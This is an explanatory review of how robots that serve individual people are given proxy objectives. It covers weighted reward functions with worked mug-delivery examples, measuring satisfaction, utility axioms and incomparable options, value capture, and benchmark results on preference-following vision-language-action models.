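# Proxy objectives for robots that must adapt to individual preferences

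## What has to be specified before a robot can serve a particular person?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers give a robot to optimise because they cannot measure, or cannot write down, what they care about. When a robot works for one person, whether at home, in a clinic or strapped to that person's leg, designers care about whether the person finds its behaviour satisfactory. No instrument can measure that directly, so they use task success, energy use, distance kept from people, or a score that a model has learned from people's choices, and hope that improving these measures serves the person better. Researchers, mostly in robotics and machine learning, study when that hope is justified and how a robot can adapt to one individual.

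### The task and the manner

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a mug on the table. The robot swings the mug across the room in five seconds, bangs it down and drags it ten centimetres over the varnish. A test that checks only whether the mug ends up on the table will count this as a success, even though the person is annoyed.

The instruction fixed a task goal, which is either met at the end or not, but left open how fast, how loudly and by what route the robot should reach it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm carrying a coffee mug down from a cabinet. It distinguishes doing the task incorrectly, such as tilting the mug until coffee spills, from doing it correctly but against a personal preference, such as carrying the mug higher above the table than the person likes. The person has a reason to grab the arm in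 both cases.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated test tasks for household robots, turns the separation into a definition. A preference is independent of the task goal and picks out, from all the movements that complete a request, the ones this user wants. The example is also a mug. One user wants the robot to keep clear of part of the table, another wants the handle turned outward, and a third wants the mug on a coaster to protect the table. The coaster makes the definition harder to apply, because a mug on a coaster is a different end state from a mug on bare wood. If the user had asked for "the mug on the coaster", the coaster would be part of the goal. It seems better to count whatever the instruction leaves open as manner, which is a lot when the instruction is short.

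People who agree completely on the goal can still want a robot to pursue it differently. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) quotes participants on how far a robot holding a kitchen utensil should stay from a stove and from a person. Seven said that the hotter the stove is, the further away the robot's hand should be. One wanted at least half the width of the countertop if the stove was on at all. Another imagined a circle around the stove, wanted the hand kept out of it, and did not care what happened outside. Six participants tied the distance from a person to the sharpness of the utensil, while one said that spoons and spatulas could go anywhere and that a knife needs more room than a fork, but "past a certain distance it doesn't matter how far they are". This evidence comes from a small number of participants and concerns only two distances.

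### From a wish to a number

A robot cannot compute "considerately". Somebody has to translate it, and the translation has a standard vocabulary.

A *trajectory* is the full course of the robot's movements and their effects during a task. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as its duration or the robot's distance from a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for an arm carrying coffee: horizontal distance to a laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome or way of acting over another. A *reward function* gives a number to each thing the robot does or brings about. It defines the robot's *objective*, the quantity that designers build or train the robot to increase. A *policy* is the rule that determines the robot's next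 movement from its current sensor readings.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what the person wants. A reward function that a designer wrote without meeting the person is a proxy. So is one that the robot inferred from the person's choices, because the inference can be wrong.

The usual reward function is a weighted sum, and both Losey and colleagues and Merker and colleagues build on it:

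$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature number $i$ along it, and the weight $w_i$ is how much one unit of that feature counts for or against. Take two deliveries of the mug and two people, with invented numbers:

| Feature | Quick delivery | Gentle delivery | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
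| Mug on the table at the end (1 or 0) | 1 | 1 | +20 | +20 |
| Duration, in seconds | 5 | 12 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Noise, in points | 6 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Centimetres dragged across the table | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Ana is working at the table. For her, the quick delivery comes to 20 − 2.5 − 12 − 5 = 0.5 and the gentle one to 20 − 6 − 2 − 0 = 12. Ben is in a hurry. For him, the quick delivery comes to 20 − 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 and the gentle one to 20 − 24 − 0.5 − 0 = −4.5. Ana prefers the gentle delivery and Ben the quick one, even though the facts in the two middle columns are the same for both.

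Both deliveries earn the twenty points for placing the mug, so an objective that contains only task success scores them equally, and incidental details of the motion planning determine which one Ana gets. A designer might sensibly add a time penalty of, say, one point per second. The quick delivery then scores 15 and the gentle one 8, so the robot bangs the mug down for everybody. This suits Ben, but Ana gets a delivery worth 0.5 to her when one worth 12 was available, and the robot's score doesn't reflect that loss.

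The weights also work as exchange rates. Switching from the gentle delivery to the quick one saves Ana seven seconds but loses 15 points for noise and scraping, so she would prefer the quick one if a second were worth more than about 2.1 points to her. A second may well be worth that much on a morning when she is late for a train.

### What the formula leaves to the designer

The features have to be chosen before their weights, because weights can't make up for a missing feature. If the list omits noise, two deliveries that differ only in loudness get the same score, however Ana feels about noise. Designers can write features by hand, train a model to extract them, or ask a language model to propose some from a description of the task. Merker and colleagues allow for all of these, but they assume that a candidate list already exists. A list can also be too long. Their simulated coffee scene,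 for example, also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which should not affect the score.

Adding up a feature along the whole trajectory also discards timing. One bang of six points and six taps of one point each give the same total. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) addressed this early on by dividing each movement into thirds and computing features separately for each, with nine numbers per third for the arm's posture alone. It did so because different parts of a movement can have different requirements. For example, a robot has to keep a full cup of coffee level while carrying it, but tilt it in a particular way to pour.

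Then there are the participants who stopped caring past a certain distance. A plain weight on distance cannot express that, because each further metre earns as much as the one before, and the robot would back away as far as the task allowed. The remedy is to bend the feature. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) measures distance to a person, at each step of the movement, as

$$1 - e^{-d}$$

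where $d$ is the distance. At $d = 0$ this gives 0, at one unit 0.63, at two 0.86 and at three 0.95. The first unit of distance therefore adds 0.63 and the third adds less than 0.09. People who want more room around a hotter stove need a different fix, since for them the right distance depends on another quantity, and the feature has to take the heat into account as well. The weighted sum can accommodate all of this, because it is linear only in the weights and a feature can be any function at all. The guesswork hasn't gone away, though. It has moved into the features.

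Losey and colleagues add one more term, which penalizes the force that the person applies to the arm, because the person wants the job done their way without having to step in. If the user has to push the robot through every movement, it saves them very little work, even if it gets everything right.

### Who makes the change, and what the robot keeps

The robot needs some way to acquire weights that fit Ana. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, adaptation and personalisation, chiefly by who starts the change and whether the robot keeps a lasting model of the user.

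In customisation, the user makes the change directly. Ana opens the settings and sets the delivery speed to slow. She knows what she changed because she chose it. But she can adjust only the parameters that the designers exposed, and her setting stays the same until she changes it again. Andriella and colleagues add that configuring a robot takes effort and puts people with less time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage.

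In adaptation, the robot initiates the change, in response to its surroundings or to what suits people in general. For example, a robot might slow down whenever anyone is sitting at the table. It needs no record of who is sitting there, so it tends to fit an average user, whom nobody in the house may resemble.

The robot also initiates personalisation, but here it infers things about one person, stores them in a user model and updates the model over repeated encounters. After some weeks it carries Ana's mug slowly and Ben's quickly, though neither has changed a setting. Andriella and colleagues give the example of an assistive robot that fits its reminders to an older adult's daily routine. In the formula, customisation lets the user set some weights by hand, adaptation applies one set of weights to changing circumstances, and personalisation estimates a separate set for each person from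 evidence such as that person's choices and corrections.

Andriella and colleagues describe these as regions of a continuum, and real robots often combine them. The distinction still matters because it reflects who is in control. Ana knows about the slow setting, but she may not know that the robot holds a model of her, or what is in it. Building a lasting model takes repeated contact, so a robot that meets someone once can do little more than adapt.

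### Robots that take instructions at home

An engineer who programs a robot for a single job can specify by hand how the robot should do it. With a general-purpose policy, nobody specifies how to carry out a command such as "put the mug on the table." One such policy, the vision-language-action model, takes in a camera view and a command in words and outputs robot movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these models are meant to handle new objects and tasks without new training for each. *KitchenVLM* (2026) credits two of them, Nvidia's GR00T and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with long and dexterous manipulation in new environments. How such a model performs a task depends largely on the recorded movements in its training data. Li and colleagues found in simulation that even a preference stated outright in the command often has little effect.

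Such robots are starting to reach homes, usually with a lot of human help. In July 2026 the San Francisco company Tau Robotics announced a pilot cleaning service, open to 1,000 households at 30 dollars an hour. Its humanoid robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* cites experts who expect wider adoption to take years. In early December the service was still taking only selected applicants, and a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that Hubei Giga World Robot planned to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households in China on free trial from the third quarter of 2026. The company 1X aims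 to deliver its NEO humanoid to the first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, at 20,000 dollars or more, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

A remote operator who sees an open laptop next to the mug can slow down even if nobody has given laptops a weight in the robot's objective. As companies hand more of the work to the robot's policy, that caution has to come from the objective or the training data.

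### Why filling in the weights is hard

The features Ana cares about and their weights are neither known nor fixed, because satisfaction is hard to measure, differs between people, and changes over time. If they were, the remaining work would be engineering.

A robot's sensors can measure time and distance, but the robot has to infer Ana's annoyance from what she says or does. Her teaching is an imperfect guide to it. Merker and colleagues point out that people have limited working memory, so someone showing a robot how to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen may steer it carefully past the hot stovetop but be inconsistent about keeping it away from people. A robot that assumes the demonstration fully reflects the person's preferences will learn to give little weight to distance from people.

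Averaging people's weights doesn't work when their preferences differ. The average of Ana's and Ben's weights gives the quick delivery 3.25 points and the gentle one 3.75. The robot therefore chooses the gentle delivery by a small margin, which suits Ana, but Ben rates that delivery at −4.5.

Losey and colleagues remark that people's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day, although their own model holds the weights constant during a task. Some of the change comes from living with the robot. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which tested a robot that handed mugs to twelve people making coffee, notes that preferences often vary as people get used to a task. It also cites earlier evidence that the distance a person finds comfortable depends on how menacing the robot's actions feel and how smoothly it moves, so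 once a robot learns to move better, the distance it learned earlier may no longer be right. Andriella and colleagues warn that keeping a user model indefinitely can entrench old assumptions about a user who has since changed.

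## Why can human satisfaction not be reduced to one number?

Even a robot that served only one person, on a single morning, would have trouble finding one number for that person's satisfaction. Nobody can observe satisfaction directly. The person may have no fixed rate at which they would trade dignity for speed, and they may work out what they want only when they have to choose.

### Asking, watching and sensing

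The easiest way to find out whether someone is satisfied is to ask. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024) studied 25 older adults in Sweden who each talked for about seven minutes with a robot that used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate its replies. Afterwards the participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with four statements: that they were satisfied with the conversation, and that it was fun, was interesting and felt strange. The last item was reverse-scored. People who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.84), which is some reason to treat the four as signs of the same thing.

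Consistent answers can still be wrong. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers, who sat in the room during these conversations. Twenty of the 25 had never interacted with a robot before, so some of the enjoyment they reported may have come from novelty. People also answer from memory, and one answer has to cover seven minutes of ups and downs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showing that what people say about an experience can also vary with when someone asks them.

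Observers can instead judge satisfaction by watching the interaction. Irfan and colleagues had three researchers rate each exchange in videos of the same conversations on a new five-point scale. The scale runs from discomfort or frustration (1) through boredom or a breakdown in the interaction (2), politely keeping up the conversation (3) and smooth, effortless talk (4) to immersion or a deeper connection with the robot (5). The raters were native Swedish speakers who spent four hours agreeing on how to apply the scale before separately rating 590 exchanges.

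| What Irfan and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between single raters, per exchange | 0.47 |
| Reliability of the three raters' average, per exchange | 0.72 |
| Observers' overall score and the user's average answer | 0.36 (p = 0.08) |
| Observers' overall score and "satisfied" | 0.39 (p = 0.06) |
| Observers' overall score and "fun" | 0.26 (p = 0.21) |
| Observers' overall score and "interesting" | 0.09 (p = 0.68) |
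| Observers' overall score and "strange", reversed | 0.42 (p = 0.04) |

The first two figures are intraclass correlations, which run from 0 to 1 and show how much of the variation in ratings comes from the people rated rather than from the raters. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and 0.72 is moderate. The remaining rows are rank correlations with the participants' own answers, and only the one for strangeness is statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one of about 0.65. The wording of the question still matters, because the observers' scores were somewhat related to whether people felt awkward but almost unrelated to whether they found the conversation interesting.

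Averaging three raters improves reliability because their individual quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share, such as taking a polite smile for pleasure. One rater was consistently more generous than the other two, and leaving that rater out raised the single-rater reliability from 0.47 to 0.74. This shows that the remaining two agreed with each other, but not that their ratings were closer to what the participants felt.

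Raters disagreed with each other and with participants about enjoyment, and no other measurement could show who was right. When one participant laughed, one rater gave the exchange a 5 for enjoyment, while the other two heard frustration and gave it a 2 and a 3. Another participant asked twice to change the subject, fidgeted and eventually appealed to the experimenters, but then gave the conversation high marks. Irfan and colleagues suspect that this participant wanted to please or was influenced by the novelty of talking to a robot. A third participant laughed off the robot's many failures and then rated the conversation lower than the raters had.

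A robot could also use sensors, such as a wristband that records heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Psychologists commonly describe emotions by two quantities, how aroused a person is and how pleasant the feeling is, and these signals mostly track arousal. Delight and alarm both involve high arousal, so they can produce similar readings, as can climbing stairs. Software that detects smiles and laughter comes closer to measuring pleasantness, but a laugh can be ambiguous, like the one the raters disagreed about.

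Training a model on observers' ratings doesn't solve this problem. Irfan and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned from the scores three annotators gave to telephone enquiries about bus times. Its output correlated highly with the annotators' scores but not with the callers' own satisfaction.

### What a utility number requires

Suppose all of this were solved, and a person could report every preference truthfully and at no cost. Would there then be a number for the robot to maximise? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities (a certain outcome is a lottery with one prize). It has four axioms:

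- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome C.

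A person's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u, a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)]$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as, for her" and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average weighted by probability.

A person's utility for an outcome is a number that comes from her choices between gambles. Ingrid, an invented 84-year-old, lives in assisted living, where a robot can dress her. Her best outcome is to dress herself safely, which has a utility of 1, and her worst is to fall while trying, which has a utility of 0. Suppose she is indifferent between the robot's help and a gamble in which she dresses herself safely with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls. The robot's help then has a utility of 0.9. The robot should therefore let her try on a day when her chance of managing safely is 95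 per cent, and help her when it is 85 per cent.

The completeness axiom guarantees that she has an answer to every such question, and continuity guarantees that some p makes her indifferent. Transitivity keeps her answers in a single order, and independence lets the robot use the 0.9 in other gambles. No utility function represents all her preferences if they violate any of these axioms.

Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences equally well, so Ingrid's 0.9 does not mean that she is 90 per cent satisfied, and it cannot be compared with a neighbour's utility. Satisfying the axioms also does not make an objective good, because they require only coherence, which someone with terrible aims can have. Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an AI system can satisfy all of them and still kill everyone.

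### When neither option is better

Of the axioms, Ingrid is most likely to violate completeness. Suppose she has two ways of getting dressed this morning. In A, the robot dresses her in five minutes and spares her bad shoulder. In B, she dresses herself while the robot hands her the clothes. That takes 25 minutes and hurts, but she has done it herself and nothing has handled her body. When asked which morning would be better, she thinks about it and says neither.

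We can check whether A and B are equally good by improving one slightly and comparing again, a test the philosopher Ruth Chang illustrates in *Hard Choices* with apple pie and lemon sorbet. Option A+ is the same as A, except that the robot warms the clothes first. Ingrid likes A+ better than A, but she still doesn't think it better than B. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B too. So they are not equally good, and since neither is better, completeness fails.

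Suppose A is worth 10 and A+ is worth 11. B would then have to be worth at least 11, because A+ is not better than B, and also at most 10, because B is not better than A, which is impossible.

One objection is that Ingrid doesn't know which she prefers. Chang replies that a person's own judgement settles some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to her right now, or whether a week of severe pain would be worse than a year of moderate headaches, so missing information can't explain why she finds them hard to answer. The reply works better for desserts than for dressing, because Ingrid is partly predicting how her shoulder will feel at noon and could be wrong. But ignorance about her shoulder may not account for all of her difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

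Philosophers disagree about how to describe a case like this. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took such options to be incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that many of them are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Others hold that "better" is vague and that these are borderline cases. Still others hold that one option is better, or the two are equal, but we can't tell which. Chang notes that parity would leave it unclear how standard utility functions could represent a rational person's preferences. Incomparability raises the same problem.

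The lack of a common unit does not by itself show that satisfaction cannot be reduced to one number. No unit measures both dignity and seconds, but Ingrid easily ranks a few seconds' wait above being left half-dressed in a corridor, and a robot can do a great deal with rankings alone. *Hard Choices* distinguishes incommensurable values, which no common unit can measure, from incomparable options, which cannot be ranked.

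Some decision theorists reply that incomplete preferences are irrational, because they let other people exploit you. Suppose Ingrid has arranged A+. Someone offers her B instead, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then someone offers her A, and she accepts that too. She has lost the warm clothes and gained nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used this kind of exploitation, called a "money pump", to argue for completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Thornley and by Petersen, answer that Ingrid can avoid it by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse A because she gave up A+, and she can follow this rule without a utility function as long as she remembers what she gave up.

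A robot can still act when a person's preferences are incomplete. One approach is to replace the single weight on a feature with a range. Suppose the robot scores each option as comfort plus w times independence, where A gets 8 for comfort and 2 for independence, A+ gets 9 and 2, and B gets 3 and 8. Suppose also that Ingrid's answers are consistent with any w between 0.5 and 2. A+ beats A whatever w is, so the robot can warm the clothes without asking. B beats A+ only if w is above 1, which the range leaves open, so the robot should leave that choice to her. Dressing her faster by not letting her pick her clothes might score 8.5 and 0. That would lose to A throughout the range, so the robot could rule it out without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest related representations, such as keeping a separate score for each value, to make hard choices explicit.

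### Reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people generally have preferences, even incomplete ones, before anybody asks. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often at the time of choosing, and that a bare ranking leaves the reasons out. Suppose Ingrid chooses to dress herself on Monday. She may value doing things for herself, or she may dislike the robot's cold gripper. If an engineer then fits a warmer gripper, she is probably more likely to accept help on Tuesday if the cold was her reason. A robot that has learned only that she preferred to dress herself can't predict whether the new gripper will change her choice.

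Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under concepts such as comfort or independence, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides. This weighing depends on context and may leave some options unranked. Ingrid might weigh independence heavily on an ordinary morning and hardly at all on the day of a funeral. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always go through these stages, since much of what people do is habit.

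Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that handling these cases by adding features to the reward function oversimplifies concepts such as helpfulness. To judge whether an action was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. You can't get that from a sensor reading, but you might from a model that reasons about people's goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a robot should aim to meet the standards that fit its role, rather than to satisfy preferences. Preferences shift with context, respond to other people's expectations and change over time, so it is unclear which ones should count for an assistant that works across many parts of someone's life. Drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, they add that people adapt what they want to what is available. A resident whom staff have always washed at six in the morning may rate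 that 5 out of 5. For a general assistant, the standard they propose is the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what the person wants, leaves hard choices to her while helping her to make them well, puts her underlying values before a passing request when the two conflict, and respects other people. If Ingrid, furious with a neighbour, told the robot to block his door, a good assistant would refuse, however much satisfaction blocking it would give her.

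This seems right about what a satisfaction score leaves out, but it is less clear that role standards can replace the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and they leave society to decide what good assistance is. Role standards also fit some people badly. A rule that a care robot must ask before every touch protects most residents, but Ingrid may find it maddening to give permission for each sleeve. The standards can limit what the robot does to satisfy her, but within those limits it still has to estimate what she likes.

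### The case for a rough number

A robot has to act, and its actions trade some values against others. If it carries a mug across the room in five seconds, it has traded quiet for speed, even if nobody wrote down an exchange rate. Leaving dignity out of the objective because no unit measures it gives it a weight of zero, and nobody can inspect or dispute that weight because it isn't written down. A crude score for dignity at least gives the user's daughter something to object to.

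Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can represent what people want in a narrow setting, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. If the system is also limited in what it can affect, a badly learned score does limited damage. Carrying a mug is plausibly such a case, but deciding whether Ingrid should move to a nursing ward is not.

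Neth gives a way to think about when a better measure is worth having. Let s* be the outcome the robot reaches by maximising its proxy. The loss from using the proxy is

$$\ell = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*)$$

the gap between the best available outcome and the one the person gets. Finding out what the person really wants is worth it only if it costs no more than ℓ. For Ana, whose mug the robot banged down to save time, the loss was 12 − 0.5 = 11.5. A single question about noise would surely cost her less than that. Twenty minutes of questions about the angle of the handle probably wouldn't be worth it. The formula assumes that u exists, however, and with incomplete preferences the subtraction may have no answer. It also takes some knowledge of u to estimate the loss, and designers turn to a proxy when they lack that knowledge.

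A number can also change the values of the person who reads it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with their friends because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. He uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone's values are rich or still forming, an institution or a device offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate the person's reasoning without their adapting it to themselves.

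If Ingrid's robot sent her, her daughter and the staff a daily independence score, she might at first only glance at it now and then. A few months later, she might be dressing herself on days when her shoulder is bad, to keep the score up. Nguyen doesn't object to the glancing, because someone who uses a number as a rule of thumb and regularly checks whether it still serves what they care about has not been captured. The harm he describes comes from losing the chance to adjust the goal. He was miserable when he pursued the standard difficulty grades in rock climbing and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. He could make that change only because he was paying attention to how the first goal made him feel, which Ingrid's score does not measure.

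He doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and shared targets help large groups act together, for instance on vaccination. Neth goes further, arguing that distortion alone can't be the complaint, because any simplified measure distorts values by definition, and proxies let people make decisions when the real thing is too complicated to measure. Neth cares about whether pursuing the measure leads to bad outcomes. This tends to happen when people pursue it so hard that they lose whatever it omits, so using a proxy may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard."

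This makes Nguyen's worry more precise, but it may also lose part of it. Neth's model treats the person's true utility as fixed and tests whether the proxy lowers it, but in the worst cases of capture the person's values move towards the proxy. Once Ingrid cares about the score for its own sake, the robot serves her very well by her current values. There is a loss only when judged by the values she had before, or would have on reflection, and the model doesn't specify which of these to use.

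### Not yet measured, or nothing to measure

Some of what a robot doesn't know about Ingrid is a matter of fact that it can't yet determine. There is a fact about whether its grip hurt her this morning, even if she was too polite to mention it, and about whether she enjoyed Tuesday's conversation at the time. Better questions, repeated measurement and better sensors should bring the robot's estimates closer to the facts. A good scale can also take a long time to develop. *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (2025) gives the size of earthquakes as an example of a value-laden concept that scientists learned to quantify. Seismologists did so by setting aside what stakeholders valued when they designed and tested their scales. That approach seems unavailable for satisfaction, because the scale is supposed to capture the person's own values.

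One person may be willing to give up more comfort for independence than another. If she has no settled view of how much she would give up, she can still answer a questionnaire that makes her pick a number from 1 to 10, but her answer will depend partly on the question. More data would make the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't measure a preference she had before she was asked.

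The two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. Robots that learn from choices usually rely on a model in which people pick the better option more often the larger the difference, so they treat an even split between A and B as a tie. One way to test this is to add the small improvement. If A and B were tied for Ingrid, warming the clothes should lead her to choose the robot's help on most mornings. If she keeps splitting her choices evenly through several clear improvements, a tie is a poor explanation. The test would take many mornings, and she might change her mind in the meantime.

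The robot doesn't need a settled philosophical account of an apparent gap in Ingrid's preferences. If the options are incomparable or on a par, or if "better" is vague at that point, more precise measurement will not reveal which one she prefers. More evidence would help only if she has a preference she can't yet identify, and even then she may want to discover it herself. Once she has chosen, the robot can record that she decided to dress herself that morning, along with her reasons.

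## What do designers measure instead, and what does it miss?

Designers usually use proxies such as completed tasks, distance from people and energy use, each of which measures only part of what Ana or Ingrid wants.

### From Ingrid's wish to a metric

Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, call this mismatch the Human-Proxy Gap. Their paper reviews research on image generators, so its evidence comes from people asking for pictures. They describe four steps at which part of a person's wish can be lost as it is turned into an objective: expressing it, putting it in machine-readable form, representing it with a proxy, and combining that proxy with other objectives.

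Suppose a laundry robot shares Ingrid's corridor, and she wants to walk to breakfast with her walking frame without being startled. She tells a carer that the robot comes too close, but doesn't mention that she minds only when it comes from behind, perhaps because she hasn't noticed this herself. The staff would have learned even less from a rating of 2 out of 5.

An engineer then records the complaint as "distance from person" so that a computer can store it. This leaves out Ingrid's fright and the direction the robot came from. Yan and Cheng note that this step often preserves explicit requirements, while subjective ones may need ratings or comparisons before a computer can use them.

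The engineer still has to turn a stored distance into an objective. They might penalise the robot whenever it is within 1.2 metres of anyone, or train a model on other residents' ratings and use its score. Either way, the robot behaves the same around Ingrid in the corridor as it does around everyone else. Yan and Cheng point out that researchers often fix in advance which qualities people may comment on. If the survey has no question about frights, the model can't learn about them.

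Finally, the engineer assigns fixed weights to distance, delivery time and battery use. When the robot is bringing her painkillers, Ingrid would like it to hurry, but the weights don't change. Yan and Cheng describe the same problem with pictures generated from a prompt. A user may at first want pictures that match the prompt, then want more variety after seeing a few candidates.

More accurate measurement doesn't close the gap. Ingrid would still jump if the robot kept exactly 1.2 metres away. Yan and Cheng distinguish the gap from prediction error, because a model can predict its target perfectly even when the target leaves out what the user needs. Their review doesn't measure how much is lost at each step, so it is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate. The losses probably matter more for robots, because someone who dislikes a picture can ask for another, but Ingrid can object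 only after the robot has frightened her.

### Task success

Li and colleagues' simulated benchmark, LIBERO-PeRM, separates preferences from task goals and shows how much a count of completed tasks can miss. It has 312 tasks, some with no preference attached, and 37 single preferences. Eight concern motion, such as "slow down" or "keep away from stove". Fourteen concern skill (how the robot handles an object), such as picking up a mug by its handle. The other fifteen are user profiles, such as a liking for dairy products or canned food, that affect which object or place the robot should choose.

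Li and colleagues score each run twice. They record whether the robot completed the task, and they give the run a label d for how well it followed the preference: 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. Preference satisfaction over N runs is

$$SA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } n \text{ completed the task}]\; d_n$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Say a robot makes four runs. It completes the first and follows the preference fully (1), completes the second and barely follows it (¼), follows it well in the third (¾) but drops the mug, and completes the fourth while ignoring it (0). Task success is 75 per cent, and satisfaction is (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 31 per cent. The third run earns nothing, so a low score can mean a robot that ignores people's wishes or one that respects them and is clumsy.

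Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models that had no training on these preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks with a motion preference but scored only 24.4 per cent on satisfaction. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average label of ¼ for the completed runs. Every run may have scored ¼, or the robot may have followed the preference fully in one run out of four and ignored it in the rest. The average does not distinguish between these cases, which would be very different for someone living with the robot.

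They then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that follow the preferences. They tested it on the same tasks and preferences, first in the layouts it had trained on and then in layouts it had not seen.

| Preference type | Tasks completed before fine-tuning | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after, familiar layout | Satisfaction after, unseen layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
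| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

In unseen layouts, satisfaction with skill and user-profile preferences fell almost back to its starting level. Much of this drop came from the robot failing to complete tasks. Across all preference types, the fine-tuned robot completed 85.0 per cent of tasks in familiar layouts and 37.5 per cent in unseen ones. When it did complete a task in an unseen layout, its average label was still about 0.76, against 0.97 in a familiar one, so it had learned something about the preferences.

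For user profiles, completion and satisfaction were equal for all six models before fine-tuning, probably because a profile changes which object the robot should pick, so a robot that ignores the profile also fails the task. Goal and manner, which were already hard to tell apart in the coaster example, can't be separated here.

The training recipe also affected performance on ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on standard tasks and then on preferences, it completed only 52.3 per cent of tasks with no preference attached. Mixing the two sets of demonstrations kept that figure at 91.0 per cent, but the model completed 66.9 per cent of tasks with a motion preference, compared with 90.0 per cent after training on preferences alone.

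The satisfaction score is also a proxy. Li and colleagues admitted a preference only if someone could state it in ordinary language, ground it in the existing scenes, satisfy it without changing the goal, score it automatically and reuse it across tasks or layouts. They excluded subjective judgements that nobody could tie to an observable result. "Speed up" qualified because software can count the steps in a run, but "Don't make me feel hurried" would not. When two preferences conflict, the benchmark takes the higher of the two scores, and it doesn't test whether the robot should have asked. Fifteen people rated the preferences for plausibility, at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but none of them lived with or used the robot. A score of 85 per cent is therefore useful evidence that the robot's movements fit a written preference, but no user has yet said whether the result was satisfactory.

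### Distance, time and smoothness

In social navigation, where a robot drives among people, how it moves matters as much as whether it arrives. The standard metrics can be calculated using only a record of where the robot and the people were. They include time to goal, path length, distance to the nearest person, and cumulative heading change, which measures smoothness by adding up the robot's turns. Many researchers also use the zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall drew around the body: intimate space up to 0.45 metres, personal space up to 1.2, social space up to 3.6, and public space beyond.

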